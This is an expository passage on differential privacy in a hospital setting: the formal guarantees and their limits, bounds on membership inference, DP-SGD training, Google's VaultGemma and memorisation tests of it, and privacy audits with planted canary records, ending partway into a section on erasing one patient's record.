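Three properties of DP matter for the rest of the hospital's work. One is **post-processing**, which means that nobody can weaken the guarantee by working on the result without going back to the data. Any conclusion drawn from the model corresponds to a set of models that would lead to it, and the definition limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any such set. The guarantee therefore covers all the model's future predictions, any smaller model that a partner builds by imitating it, and any comparison with outside sources. Dwork and Roth mention that someone once identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" data with voter registration records. With DP, such a match reveals almost nothing more about a person who is in the data than about one who is not. But if the hospital measures the model's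 exact accuracy on its training records and publishes the figure, the original guarantee doesn't cover that figure, because the hospital went back to the data to calculate it.

**Composition** is the rule for combining the guarantees of several results from the same records. If the hospital published its infection count 100 times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the figures and get close to the true count. In the basic rule, the epsilons add up and so do the deltas, so 100 results with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of at most 10. Vadhan also proves a sharper rule, in which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of results, because some results suggest that the patient's record is present and others that it is absent, so the evidence partly cancels out. Under this rule, the total for the 100 results falls to about 6 if the hospital accepts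 an extra 0.00001 in delta. Composition matters for neural networks because each of the thousands of training steps uses the records again.

The same person may also be in many databases. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls the choice of epsilon a social question, partly because privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime. The hospital can account for its own releases but not for those of an insurer or a pharmacy.

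**Group privacy** extends the guarantee from one record to several. Suppose two patients leave. Removing one of them changes the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε plus δ, and removing the other does the same to what remains. Together, the factor is e^(2ε) and the slack is δ + e^ε × δ, because the factor for the first removal also multiplies the delta from the second. For *k* records, the epsilon is *k*ε, and the delta is at most

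δ × *k* × e^((*k*−1)ε).

The delta grows so fast with the number of records that the guarantee soon becomes meaningless. If one record has an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, two records have an epsilon of 2 and a delta of about 0.00005. For ten records, the epsilon is 10 and the delta is 0.81, which is hardly a limit. For the 40 patients from group B, the formula gives a delta far above 1. The hospital could get a stronger guarantee by starting with an epsilon of 0.1 and the same delta, which gives the 40 patients an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 0.02.

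This formula holds for every DP procedure, so it can overstate the privacy loss for a particular one. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, show that this happens when each training step uses a random sample of the records, as in DP-SGD, the standard method for neural networks. By analysing the sampling directly, they could reach the same group guarantee with less than a tenth of the noise in several practical settings. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd*, have since worked out tight bounds for DP-SGD. A hospital that expects 40 requests should therefore calculate the guarantee for 40 records from its training settings and use the general formula only as a fallback.

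### From epsilon to a limit on attacks

A membership inference attack on one patient is a rule that answers "member" for some models and "non-member" for the rest. Let *S* be the set of models for which it answers "member". The true positive rate is the probability that training with her record produces a model in *S*, and the false positive rate is the probability that training without it does. Putting these into the definition gives

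true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The same argument works for the models outside *S*. If the hospital trained without her record, the attack correctly answers "non-member" with a probability of 1 minus the false positive rate. If it trained with her record, the same answer is a miss, so

1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × miss rate + δ.

An attack that rarely misclassifies non-members must therefore miss many members. With an epsilon of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack must miss at least 99.7% of members under the first inequality and at least 37% under the second. Both inequalities become weak when epsilon is large.

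Adding the two inequalities shows that an attack's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive rate and the share of non-members it correctly identifies, is at most (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). Balanced accuracy is also the tester's chance of winning the membership game when a fair coin decides membership. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) derived an equivalent formula in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, and it is tighter than earlier ones. At an epsilon of 1 it gives 73%, while an earlier bound gives 82% and a still earlier one gives no limit. Older documents may therefore quote a weaker bound for the same guarantee.

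| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Best balanced accuracy | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no useful limit | 99.97% | 97% |

At this false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker guessing at random would identify 0.1% of members, or 10 of the hospital's 10,000 patients. An epsilon of 1 allows an attacker to identify at most 27, and an epsilon of 4 allows about 550. LiRA, a strong attack, identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, more than the 5.5% that an epsilon of 4 would allow. At an epsilon of 8, the definition allows an attack that is almost always right.

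The last column of the table concerns an insurer who starts with a suspicion. The model can multiply the odds that the patient was in the training data by at most e^ε, because that is the largest possible likelihood ratio between training with her record and training without it. For a random resident of the region, the insurer's odds start at 1 to 99. At an epsilon of 2, they can rise to at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. The model can also lower them, but not below a probability of about 0.14%. Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, prove the general formula. If *p* is the prior probability, the attacker's belief can reach at most

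1 / (1 + e^(−ε) × (1 − *p*)/*p*).

An insurer who already has a list of cancer patients, half of them in the data, starts out 50% confident that any given patient on the list is in the data, and can become up to 88% confident at the same epsilon. The guarantee limits how much the model can raise the insurer's confidence, so the final figure still depends on what the insurer knew before.

The formula assumes that δ is 0. Thudi and colleagues constructed an example, using a simple prediction model with a small positive δ, in which nothing limits how certain a positive answer can be. This can happen because some rare results might be possible only with the patient's record, and anyone who saw one would know that she was in the data. Under the definition, a result that has zero probability without her record has a probability of at most δ with it, or one in 100,000 here. The hospital can tell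 her that the 7% limit applies apart from a very small chance of a worse outcome, but it shouldn't present the limit as absolute.

### Why attacks often fail at a large epsilon

Companies often deploy systems with an epsilon of 7 or more. At an epsilon of 7, the formal guarantee is so weak that it allows an attack that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Yet the strongest known attacks have done poorly against models with an epsilon of 8 or more. Lowy, Li and colleagues set out to explain this difference in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*.

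Part of the explanation is that DP assumes a very well-informed attacker, who may know every record except the one in question. A real insurer doesn't know the other 9,999 records, so it can't tell whether a small shift in the model comes from the patient's record or someone else's. Lowy and colleagues modelled an attacker who knows only the larger pool of people from which a random half was drawn to form the data set. For one standard DP procedure, which picks an option from a list, favouring better ones, they found populations in which an epsilon of 7.5 protected against this attacker as well as an epsilon of 0.1 would. The attacker's chance of success fell from above 99.9% to at most 52.5%.

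The other part is that DP has to hold for the worst possible data set, and real data are usually easier to protect. In the simulations, the gap was widest when everyone in the data looked alike and narrowed as the records became more spread out, because outliers are easier to spot. The simulations used only six records, since computing time grows exponentially with the size of the data set, so they show how the gap can arise but don't measure it for a neural network. They also suggest that the hospital shouldn't apply an average gap to a patient from group B, who may well be an outlier.

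In *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* (2023), Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues study a case very close to the hospital's, in which the data never leave the building but outsiders receive the model. They calculate the exact error rates of an attacker who lacks the full training data, and propose that a "privacy certificate" could give both these and the worst-case figures. They stress that the more favourable figures are not a DP guarantee, because they depend on what the attacker doesn't know.

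That condition can fail after the hospital has released the model. A data breach could expose most of the other records, or a former employee could keep a copy, and the hospital can't withdraw a model that outsiders have already downloaded. Attacks also get better, and LiRA is already stronger than the earlier loss attack. A DP guarantee still holds in all these cases because of its post-processing property. A failed attack at an epsilon of 8 is useful evidence about present risk, but the hospital should report it as a test result and leave the guarantee in the table unchanged.

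### What the guarantee leaves out

DP doesn't protect anyone from conclusions that would hold without their record. In Dwork's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, rise. The finding harms her, though it may also help her if it persuades her to stop smoking. Dwork and Roth take the view that the study did not leak her information, since its effect on her would have been the same if she had not taken part.

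Suppose the hospital's model shows that 30% of smokers have complications, compared with 10% of other patients. An insurer who knows that the patient smokes will triple its estimate of her risk, even if the hospital trained the model with an epsilon of 0.01. The bounds in the last column of the table apply only to the insurer's belief that her record was in the data. For everything else, Vadhan states the corresponding promise that an attacker could have learned almost as much about a person from the other people's records. Erasing her record would not lower the insurer's estimate. A hospital that worries about such findings has to decide whether to publish them at all, and epsilon doesn't help with that decision.

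For the same reason, the guarantee for the patient's record doesn't cover the family mutation in her sister's record or a letter in which her husband's doctor mentions her illness. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Frank McSherry between secrets about you and secrets from you. DP protects secrets from you, meaning the information you contributed, but other people may have contributed information about you too.

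Duplicates weaken the guarantee by an amount the hospital can calculate. If the database contains five records for the patient, one for each admission, and the guarantee covers one entry at a time, then her records count as a group and her epsilon rises from 1 to 5. The highest true positive rate a membership inference attack can reach at 0.1% false positives rises from 0.27% to about 15%. The hospital can fix this by choosing a privacy unit that covers all of a person's data, but it has to do so before training.

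DP also doesn't hide facts about large groups. A model can reveal that patients in group B have more complications than others, because that is a fact about 200 people. To give the whole group an epsilon of 1 through the general formula, the hospital would need an epsilon of 0.005 for each person. In a simple count, the noise would then have a spread *b* of 200, as large as the group itself, and doctors would learn almost nothing about group B from the count. The hospital can't both hide a fact about the group and learn it for the group's benefit.

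The definition also doesn't ensure that the results are useful. A program that ignores the data and prints random predictions has an epsilon of 0. For a useful procedure, the loss of accuracy depends on how many people each result covers. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of 14. If the hospital divides a noisy count of complications by the size of the group, this is an error of 0.14 percentage points for the 9,800 patients in group A and 7 percentage points for the 200 in group B. The same protection therefore makes results less accurate for the smaller group, and the hospital has to measure that loss separately. Vadhan adds that DP is unsuitable for acting on one particular person in the data, such as choosing a candidate for a drug trial, because the answer would have to depend heavily on that person's record.

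### The dispute over correlated records

Many researchers have written that DP works only if the records are independent, which they rarely are in a hospital. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala made an influential case for this in 2011, and Tschantz and colleagues explain the problem with an example based on theirs. Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. If Ada has the disease, Byron is more likely to have it, so her condition can affect both of their entries. With an epsilon of 0.5, her own entry can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.6. When both entries are counted, the factor can be as high as 2.7, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1.

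Humphries and colleagues extend the objection to membership inference. In the usual game, members and non-members come from the same population, and the limits in the table apply. They change the game so that all the members come from one hospital and all the non-members from others. The records are then no longer independent, because one Cleveland patient in the data makes it likely that the rest are from Cleveland too. In the extreme case where all *n* records are identical, the likelihood ratio can be as high as e^(*n*ε), which is too large to be a useful limit for 10,000 patients.

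The researchers tested this with existing attacks on small neural networks trained with DP. In one experiment, the data came from heart patients in Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach. The members were patients from one place and the non-members were patients from the other three. In another, a clustering program split census and criminal justice records into two dissimilar halves, and the researchers trained on one of them. In every comparison, the attacks did significantly better than when the researchers mixed members and non-members at random. With the artificial split, the attacks could identify members perfectly despite DP. They had no information about how the groups differed.

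These results don't show that the attacks detected individual records. A model trained on Cleveland patients fits Cleveland patients better, including those not in its training data, so a low loss may show only where a patient was treated. An attack of this kind would probably also classify a Cleveland patient who had refused to take part as a member. The problem resembles that of the flawed tests on language models in which the members were older texts and the non-members newer ones. But the distinction doesn't matter to a patient if an insurer correctly concludes that she was treated at a cancer hospital. Humphries and colleagues write that DP doesn't give meaningful protection when membership inference includes such dependencies, but that this doesn't make DP "broken or flawed".

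Tschantz and colleagues reply that the two sides use "change" in different senses. The statistical sense is how differently the result would look to an observer who learned that Ada has the disease. Learning this also tells the observer something about Byron, so DP limits the difference only under an extra assumption, such as that the two are independent. Without such an assumption, a strong association between Ada's entry and the result can remain. The causal sense is how much the result would change if someone altered Ada's entry in the database and left everything else alone. DP limits this effect to a factor of e^ε however closely Ada and Byron are related, because altering her entry does nothing to his.

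The reply is right that the definition compares two data sets and doesn't mention where the records came from. But *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025), a study of systems in which each person adds noise before handing over their data, still describes DP as assuming that the attributes in the data are unrelated. That objection is fair when a guarantee covers each attribute separately. Suppose one report protects a patient's diagnosis and another protects her prescription, each with an epsilon of 1. Someone who sees both gets two noisy pieces of information about the same illness, and composition gives a total epsilon of 2. If the guarantee covers her whole record at once, correlations within the record don't weaken it.

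The causal sense is the relevant one for an erasure request, because the patient is asking the hospital to undo her record's effect on the model, and DP limits that effect. If she asks instead what people could learn about her from the model, the hospital has to count the related records too. At an epsilon of 1 per record, it can promise that removing both sisters' records together would change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 7.4, apart from the small delta. It can't promise that a stranger would learn nothing about the mutation, because other families with the same mutation may also be in the data.

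## Training a model with differential privacy and checking the result

One patient's record can change a hospital's count by at most 1, so the hospital knows how much noise to add to protect the patient. Ordinary training doesn't limit one record's effect in this way. An unusual record can produce a large gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to every parameter, and so change the model a lot. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) caps the size of each record's gradient, then adds noise to hide that record's contribution.

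### DP-SGD step by step

Before training, the hospital sets a clipping limit *C*, a noise multiplier σ, a sampling probability *q* and the number of steps. At each step, the software does the following.

1. It draws a batch by including each patient's record with probability *q*, independently of the others. With *q* = 1%, a batch contains about 100 of the 10,000 records.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average over the batch.
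3. It measures the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrinks any that is longer than *C* to length *C*, without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, and then adds to each entry of the sum a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × *C*.
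5. It divides the result by the expected batch size, 100, and updates the parameters. It doesn't use the actual batch size, because that depends on whether the patient's record was in the batch.
6. A program called a privacy accountant adds the step to a running total of the privacy spent.

Clipping ensures that the patient's record can change the sum by at most *C*. Her record is also in only about one batch in a hundred, and an attacker doesn't know which ones, so an average step reveals much less about her than a step known to include her record.

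For each step, the accountant works out how much more likely each possible result is with her record than without it, in the worst case. It combines these distributions over all the steps, rather than simply adding up epsilons, and finds the smallest epsilon that holds for the chosen delta. Suppose the hospital runs 2,000 steps with *q* = 1% and σ = 1, so that each record is in about 20 batches. The total epsilon is a little under 3 at a delta of 0.00001. If every step used every record with the same noise, the total would be over 1,000.

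This calculation assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, so the hospital can also release intermediate versions of the model without weakening the privacy guarantee. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, conjectures that for neural networks in general, keeping the intermediate models secret would improve the guarantee only marginally, if at all.

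### Choosing the settings

The first choice is the privacy unit, because the software clips once per unit. If a patient has five admissions, the hospital can compute one gradient from all five and clip that, so the guarantee covers all the data it holds on her. The model then learns less from patients with long histories. Developers of language models often use a fixed length of text as the unit, because web text isn't labelled with the people it concerns. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) recommends protecting all of a user's data as one unit where the developer can tell which data belong to which user, as a hospital can.

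After choosing epsilon and delta, the hospital uses the accountant to find the smallest σ that meets them. A larger epsilon allows less noise, but Sinha and McKenna found that raising epsilon alone brings diminishing returns. The developer also needs more data or computation to benefit fully.

Larger batches are the main way to use extra computation to improve accuracy. Suppose the hospital raises the expected batch size from 100 to 1,000 and takes 200 steps instead of 2,000. Each record is still in about 20 batches, but that is now one batch in ten instead of one in a hundred, so σ has to rise from 1 to roughly 2.5 to keep the same epsilon. Because the noise is averaged over ten times as many records, the noise in the average still falls to about a quarter of what it was. But the model also gets fewer updates, so the hospital can't increase the batch size indefinitely.

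The accountant's result also depends on how the software draws its batches. Including each record independently, as in the steps above, is called Poisson sampling, which produces batches of varying size and is slow when the data don't fit in memory. Most training software instead shuffles the records and cuts the list into equal batches. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) points out that most practical implementations do this but report privacy figures calculated for Poisson sampling. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so the true epsilon may be higher than the reported one. A hospital that buys a DP model should ask the supplier how it drew its batches and which sampling method its epsilon was calculated for.

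The hospital can also start from a model that someone else trained without DP on public data. This helps because the hospital can then train fewer parameters, and DP training adds noise to each one. For *d* parameters, the noise in the average gradient has a typical length of σ × *C* × √*d* divided by the batch size. With 10,000 parameters, batches of 100, σ = 1 and *C* = 1, the length is 1, which is the maximum length of the average gradient itself. If the hospital trains only a last layer of 100 parameters on a pretrained model, the length falls to 0.1. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) uses this approach to fine-tune a large pretrained code-completion model on private code.

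Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, since the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The first model may already have memorised personal information, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase it. For the hospital, the approach is reasonable if the public data contain nothing about its patients. If a patient's case is also in a published report that the first model trained on, the hospital's epsilon doesn't cover that copy.

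### VaultGemma, a language model trained privately from the start

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter LLM trained with DP from the first step. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, mostly English text from the web, code and scientific articles. Google split this into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens and used the sequence as the privacy unit. Training ran for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, so each sequence appeared in a batch about four times on average. The noise multiplier was 0.614. The guarantee is an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence.

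With a billion parameters and a batch this large, the noise is typically about 4% as long as the clipping limit, even though √*d* is over 30,000. Google chose the settings with the help of formulas from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which predict a model's loss from its size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. Sinha and McKenna report that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training.

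Google handled the varying size of Poisson batches by giving each step a fixed number of places. The software padded draws that were too small and dropped sequences from draws that were too large. The published settings imply 524,288 places. The standard deviation of the draw size is only about 720 sequences, so a draw would practically never have exceeded the limit. The places beyond the average draw size were mostly empty, but they made up less than 2% of the batch.

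The delta offers less protection than it appears to, because it is slightly larger than one divided by the number of records and should be far smaller. With Gaussian noise, when the privacy loss exceeds epsilon, it usually does so only slightly, but the guarantee alone would allow a procedure that occasionally released a whole sequence.

Training with differential privacy greatly reduced accuracy. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. HellaSwag asks which continuation of a short scene is most plausible, ARC-E contains easy school science questions, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

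| Model | Training | HellaSwag | ARC-E | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | DP, epsilon 2 | 39.1% | 51.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Non-private | 61.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | Non-private | 47.9% | 51.1% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That description fits its result on ARC-E, but overstates its performance on HellaSwag and understates it on TriviaQA. Gemma 3 had a newer training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

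No larger model trained from scratch with DP seems to have followed. Google Research's list of posts, *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, shows none between November 2025 and October 2026. In June 2026, a member of the VaultGemma team gave a talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, about fine-tuning existing models on a company's private data. Another company may have trained a larger model with DP without announcing it, but the public work has moved towards fine-tuning, which is the more realistic option for a hospital.

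### Seven copies of the same document

VaultGemma's guarantee limits the influence of one sequence. Google gave more weight to better sources, so a document could appear in the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee counts each copy as a separate record. For a text that fits into one sequence and appears seven times, the general formula for group privacy gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 0.0001. This epsilon allows an outcome to be 1.2 million times as likely with the text as without it, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for such a text.

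The formula can overstate the loss, so Ganesh developed an exact calculation for groups of records in DP-SGD and added it to Google's open-source accounting library. In his test, with 2,000 steps and a sampling probability of 1%, it gave lower figures than the formula, especially for larger groups. But epsilon still grew roughly in proportion to group size, even when it reached about 50. An exact calculation for VaultGemma would therefore probably not bring epsilon for seven copies far below 14.

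Long documents cause a similar problem. A patient's file of 5,000 tokens would fill about five sequences, so her epsilon would be about 10 even if the file were in the data only once. A hospital may also send the same letter to a family doctor, a specialist and an insurer, and all these copies may end up in one archive.

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation using about a million samples of its training data, spread evenly over the sources. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and checked whether the model produced the next 50. Google found no memorisation, even when it counted near matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model it tested showed some.

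*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated the test on texts that a model is more likely to memorise. It used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and excluded trivially repetitive ones. Each passage's opening had only one continuation anywhere in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private Meta model of the same size, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%.

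This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which promises little about a text with many copies. Passages that appear five times in one public collection probably appear more often on the web as a whole, and even five copies have an epsilon of 10 under the general formula. When they released VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna said that it has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain. Diwan and colleagues agree that Google's result is consistent with the guarantee, but they object that Google's samples mostly contained text that appears once, which language models rarely memorise anyway.

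The size of DP's effect in their test is uncertain. Larger models memorise more, so size may explain part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2, and Llama was trained on different data. The researchers also prompted VaultGemma 200 times with phrases such as "Email address of … is". In two cases it produced details of real people, which they checked on the web. Because Google has not published the training data, the researchers could not tell whether the model had memorised these details, and they don't present them as proof that it had.

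### Rare facts and false ones

DP-SGD hides what only a few records contain, including rare facts that the hospital would like the model to learn. A model that has not learned a fact may still answer questions about it. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from their titles. A program then split each article into claims and checked what share the real Wikipedia article supported. On 231 science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

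Private fine-tuning did less damage. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data. On articles about recent AI products, the share of supported claims was 37.7% without DP, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at an epsilon of 8 showed no measurable gain on these topics. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge.

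The automatic scores are rough because the program and human raters often disagreed about whether the source supported a claim. But the raters found the same pattern. In the better articles, they judged that the source supported 54% of claims from the non-private model and 32% of claims from the model with an epsilon of 16.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at 13 or below the model learned none, even after 900 exposures. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency. These thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, which reproduced some frequent text at an epsilon of 2 because its training averaged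 the noise over half a million sequences per step. A hospital's collection of letters is much closer to the small experiment. If the hospital fine-tunes a model privately to draft discharge letters, it should check the drafts for invented details. Such a model would miss facts like a rare complication among the 200 patients of group B, and noise tends to reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

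### A lower limit on the noise

Ertan and van Dijk proved that DP-SGD needs a minimum amount of noise to protect against the strongest possible attacker, who sees every noisy update. For one pass over shuffled data in *M* batches, if the noise multiplier is below 1/√(2 ln *M*), the attacker's best trade-off between false positives and misses beats random guessing by at least a fixed margin. In the hospital's case, *M* is 100, so the threshold is 0.33. With less noise than that, the attacker would win the membership game at least about 72% of the time. The same threshold holds for Poisson sampling, but the attacker's minimum advantage is somewhat smaller.

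The threshold falls very slowly as the data grow. With batches of 256, it is about 0.24 for a collection of 1.3 million images and 0.17 for one of 5.8 billion. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, noise at this level cut accuracy after 25 passes from 82.2% to 43.4%. Reaching the threshold is necessary for privacy but far from sufficient, since epsilon was still at least 219, too high to give meaningful protection.

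These results don't rule out useful private training. The batches were small, and accuracy was 61.9% with batches of 512. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is nearly three times its threshold, and its huge batches made that noise tolerable. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the worst-case attacker that the definition assumes, not to the algorithm.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes a related criticism. DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the model's parameters, but most users of a deployed language model see only its outputs, so the developer accepts the drawbacks of protection it may not need. The criticism is fair if the hospital keeps the model on its own server and only answers queries, but if it gives a partner the model file, it needs the stronger protection.

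### Audits with planted records

An accountant calculates epsilon from the settings it receives, but doesn't check whether the software followed them. Suppose the hospital's batch is too large for its computer, so the software splits it into 64 parts and adds noise to each. Independent noise partly cancels out, so each part needs one eighth of the noise intended for the whole batch. If a programmer gives each part one sixty-fourth instead, the sum has only an eighth of the intended noise. The model trains normally and is more accurate than it should be, while the accountant still reports an epsilon of 3. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) describes DP-SGD as difficult to implement correctly because it needs special batching, separate clipping for each example and carefully calibrated noise. The paper's open-source library, parts of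 which Google used for VaultGemma, provides tested code for these steps. It also includes tools for auditing, which uses attacks to test how much the trained model actually reveals.

The classic audit uses the limit on attacks that follows from the definition of DP. Rearranged, it says that the true epsilon is at least

ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

The auditor invents a record that should be easy to detect, called a canary, such as a patient with a very improbable combination of values. They train the model 1,000 times with the canary and 1,000 times without it, and run a membership inference attack on every model. Suppose the attack flags the canary in 300 of the models trained with it and in 50 of the others. The ratio of the two rates is 6, which suggests an epsilon of about 1.8. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least 1.4, and can reject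 a supplier's claim that it is 1 at that confidence level.

The number of training runs limits how large an epsilon such an audit can demonstrate. Even if the attack were right about all 2,000 models, the auditor could show only that epsilon is at least 5.6, because an attack with a nonzero false positive rate can still produce no false positives in 1,000 runs. Training so many models is also infeasible when the models are large. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of runs at far more than 100.

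Newer audits need only one training run because they plant many canaries at once. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the method.

1. The hospital writes 1,000 fictitious patient records and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. It trains the model once.
3. The auditor, who doesn't know how the coins fell, computes the model's loss on all 1,000 records.
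4. The auditor guesses "in" for the records with the lowest loss and "out" for those with the highest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates the smallest epsilon that could plausibly explain them.

If epsilon is 1, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right, ignoring the small delta. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are correct. This would be extremely unlikely if epsilon were 1, and it shows with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least 1.6. The auditor should decide beforehand how many guesses to make. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* reports the highest bound from a search over many combinations, which can make a leak look larger than it is unless the search is corrected for.

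Auditing with a single training run takes less compute than auditing with many, but it is less sensitive. Dagréou and colleagues explain that canaries interfere with each other, which makes each one harder to detect, and propose designing the canaries to avoid this. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) finds that existing methods also lose sensitivity by reducing each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess, so a score far above the threshold counts no more than one just above it. The paper's method uses the whole distribution of scores and gets tighter results.

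The choice of canaries matters as much as the statistics. A canary that resembles ordinary records is hard to detect, but a language model may not learn anything from a string of random words. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) have the language model write the canaries, at a setting that makes it choose improbable words more often, which produces odd but mostly coherent texts. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 12 billion parameters on a company's emails, and kept 3,000 similar canaries out of the data for comparison. They scored each canary by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. Their canaries gave stronger signals than earlier designs. Most of these tests used models trained without DP, so they show how sensitive the audit is, not how well DP-SGD works.

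These canaries contain no patient's data, so hospital staff can read them freely. The hospital can also insert each one several times to see what the model reveals about a group, for example 40 times to imitate the worst case for the 40 patients from group B. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model the hospital will use, although the fictitious patients will then slightly influence its predictions.

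### Why an audit can refute a claim but not prove it

An audit gives a lower bound on epsilon. If that bound is above the claimed epsilon, either the software or the calculation is wrong, apart from the small chance of a statistical fluke. If it is below, the claim may be true, or the audit may have been too weak. DP has to hold for every record and data set, but an audit tests only a few canaries in one data set with one attack.

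*Beyond Membership* (2025) shows that an audit can weaken for reasons unrelated to privacy. Canaries that look like training examples became harder to detect as the number of training steps grew, and the results also changed with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Clipping had little effect on canaries built directly as gradients of nearly the maximum length, but an auditor can insert these only with access to the training process. An audit result of 0.3 for a model with a claimed epsilon of 3 therefore doesn't justify promising patients an epsilon of 0.3.

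An outsider also can't plant canaries in a model that is already trained. A hospital that buys one has to rely on the supplier's audit or check the training another way, such as by verifying the program that ran. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now does this for the language models in its Android keyboard. Phones encrypt their training data before sending it to Google. Only specially protected hardware can decrypt the data, and only to run programs that Google has already published in a public log. Anyone can read these programs and check how they clip, add noise and limit each phone's contribution.

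An English model trained this way had a privacy budget a third the size of the current model's, and it did no worse on the main measures of typing in a live test with 3.5 million phones per group. The researchers state the budgets in a unit other than epsilon. They convert to epsilons of about 3.4 for the new model and 6.1 for the current one, at a delta of 0.00001. Google has so far used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, far smaller than VaultGemma but large enough for a hospital's prediction model.

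Unlike an audit, this check doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, but it shows only which program ran. Somebody still has to confirm that the program's steps justify the claimed epsilon. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current versions of the protected hardware have known security weaknesses.

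## Removing one person's record from a trained model

The first erasure request comes from a woman in group B. The hospital trained a model on her record and 9,999 others, and it has four options for handling the model.

| Procedure | What the hospital needs beforehand | Work after the request | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | The training data | A full training run | Exact |
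| Retrain one shard | A model trained in separate shards, the data and saved copies | Part of a training run | Exact, compared with another sharded model |
| Update the model and add noise | A suitable type of model, usually the data, sometimes noise in the original training | From a single calculation to nearly a full run | Certified |
| Leave a DP model as it is | A model trained with DP | None | Certified, with the epsilon of the original training |

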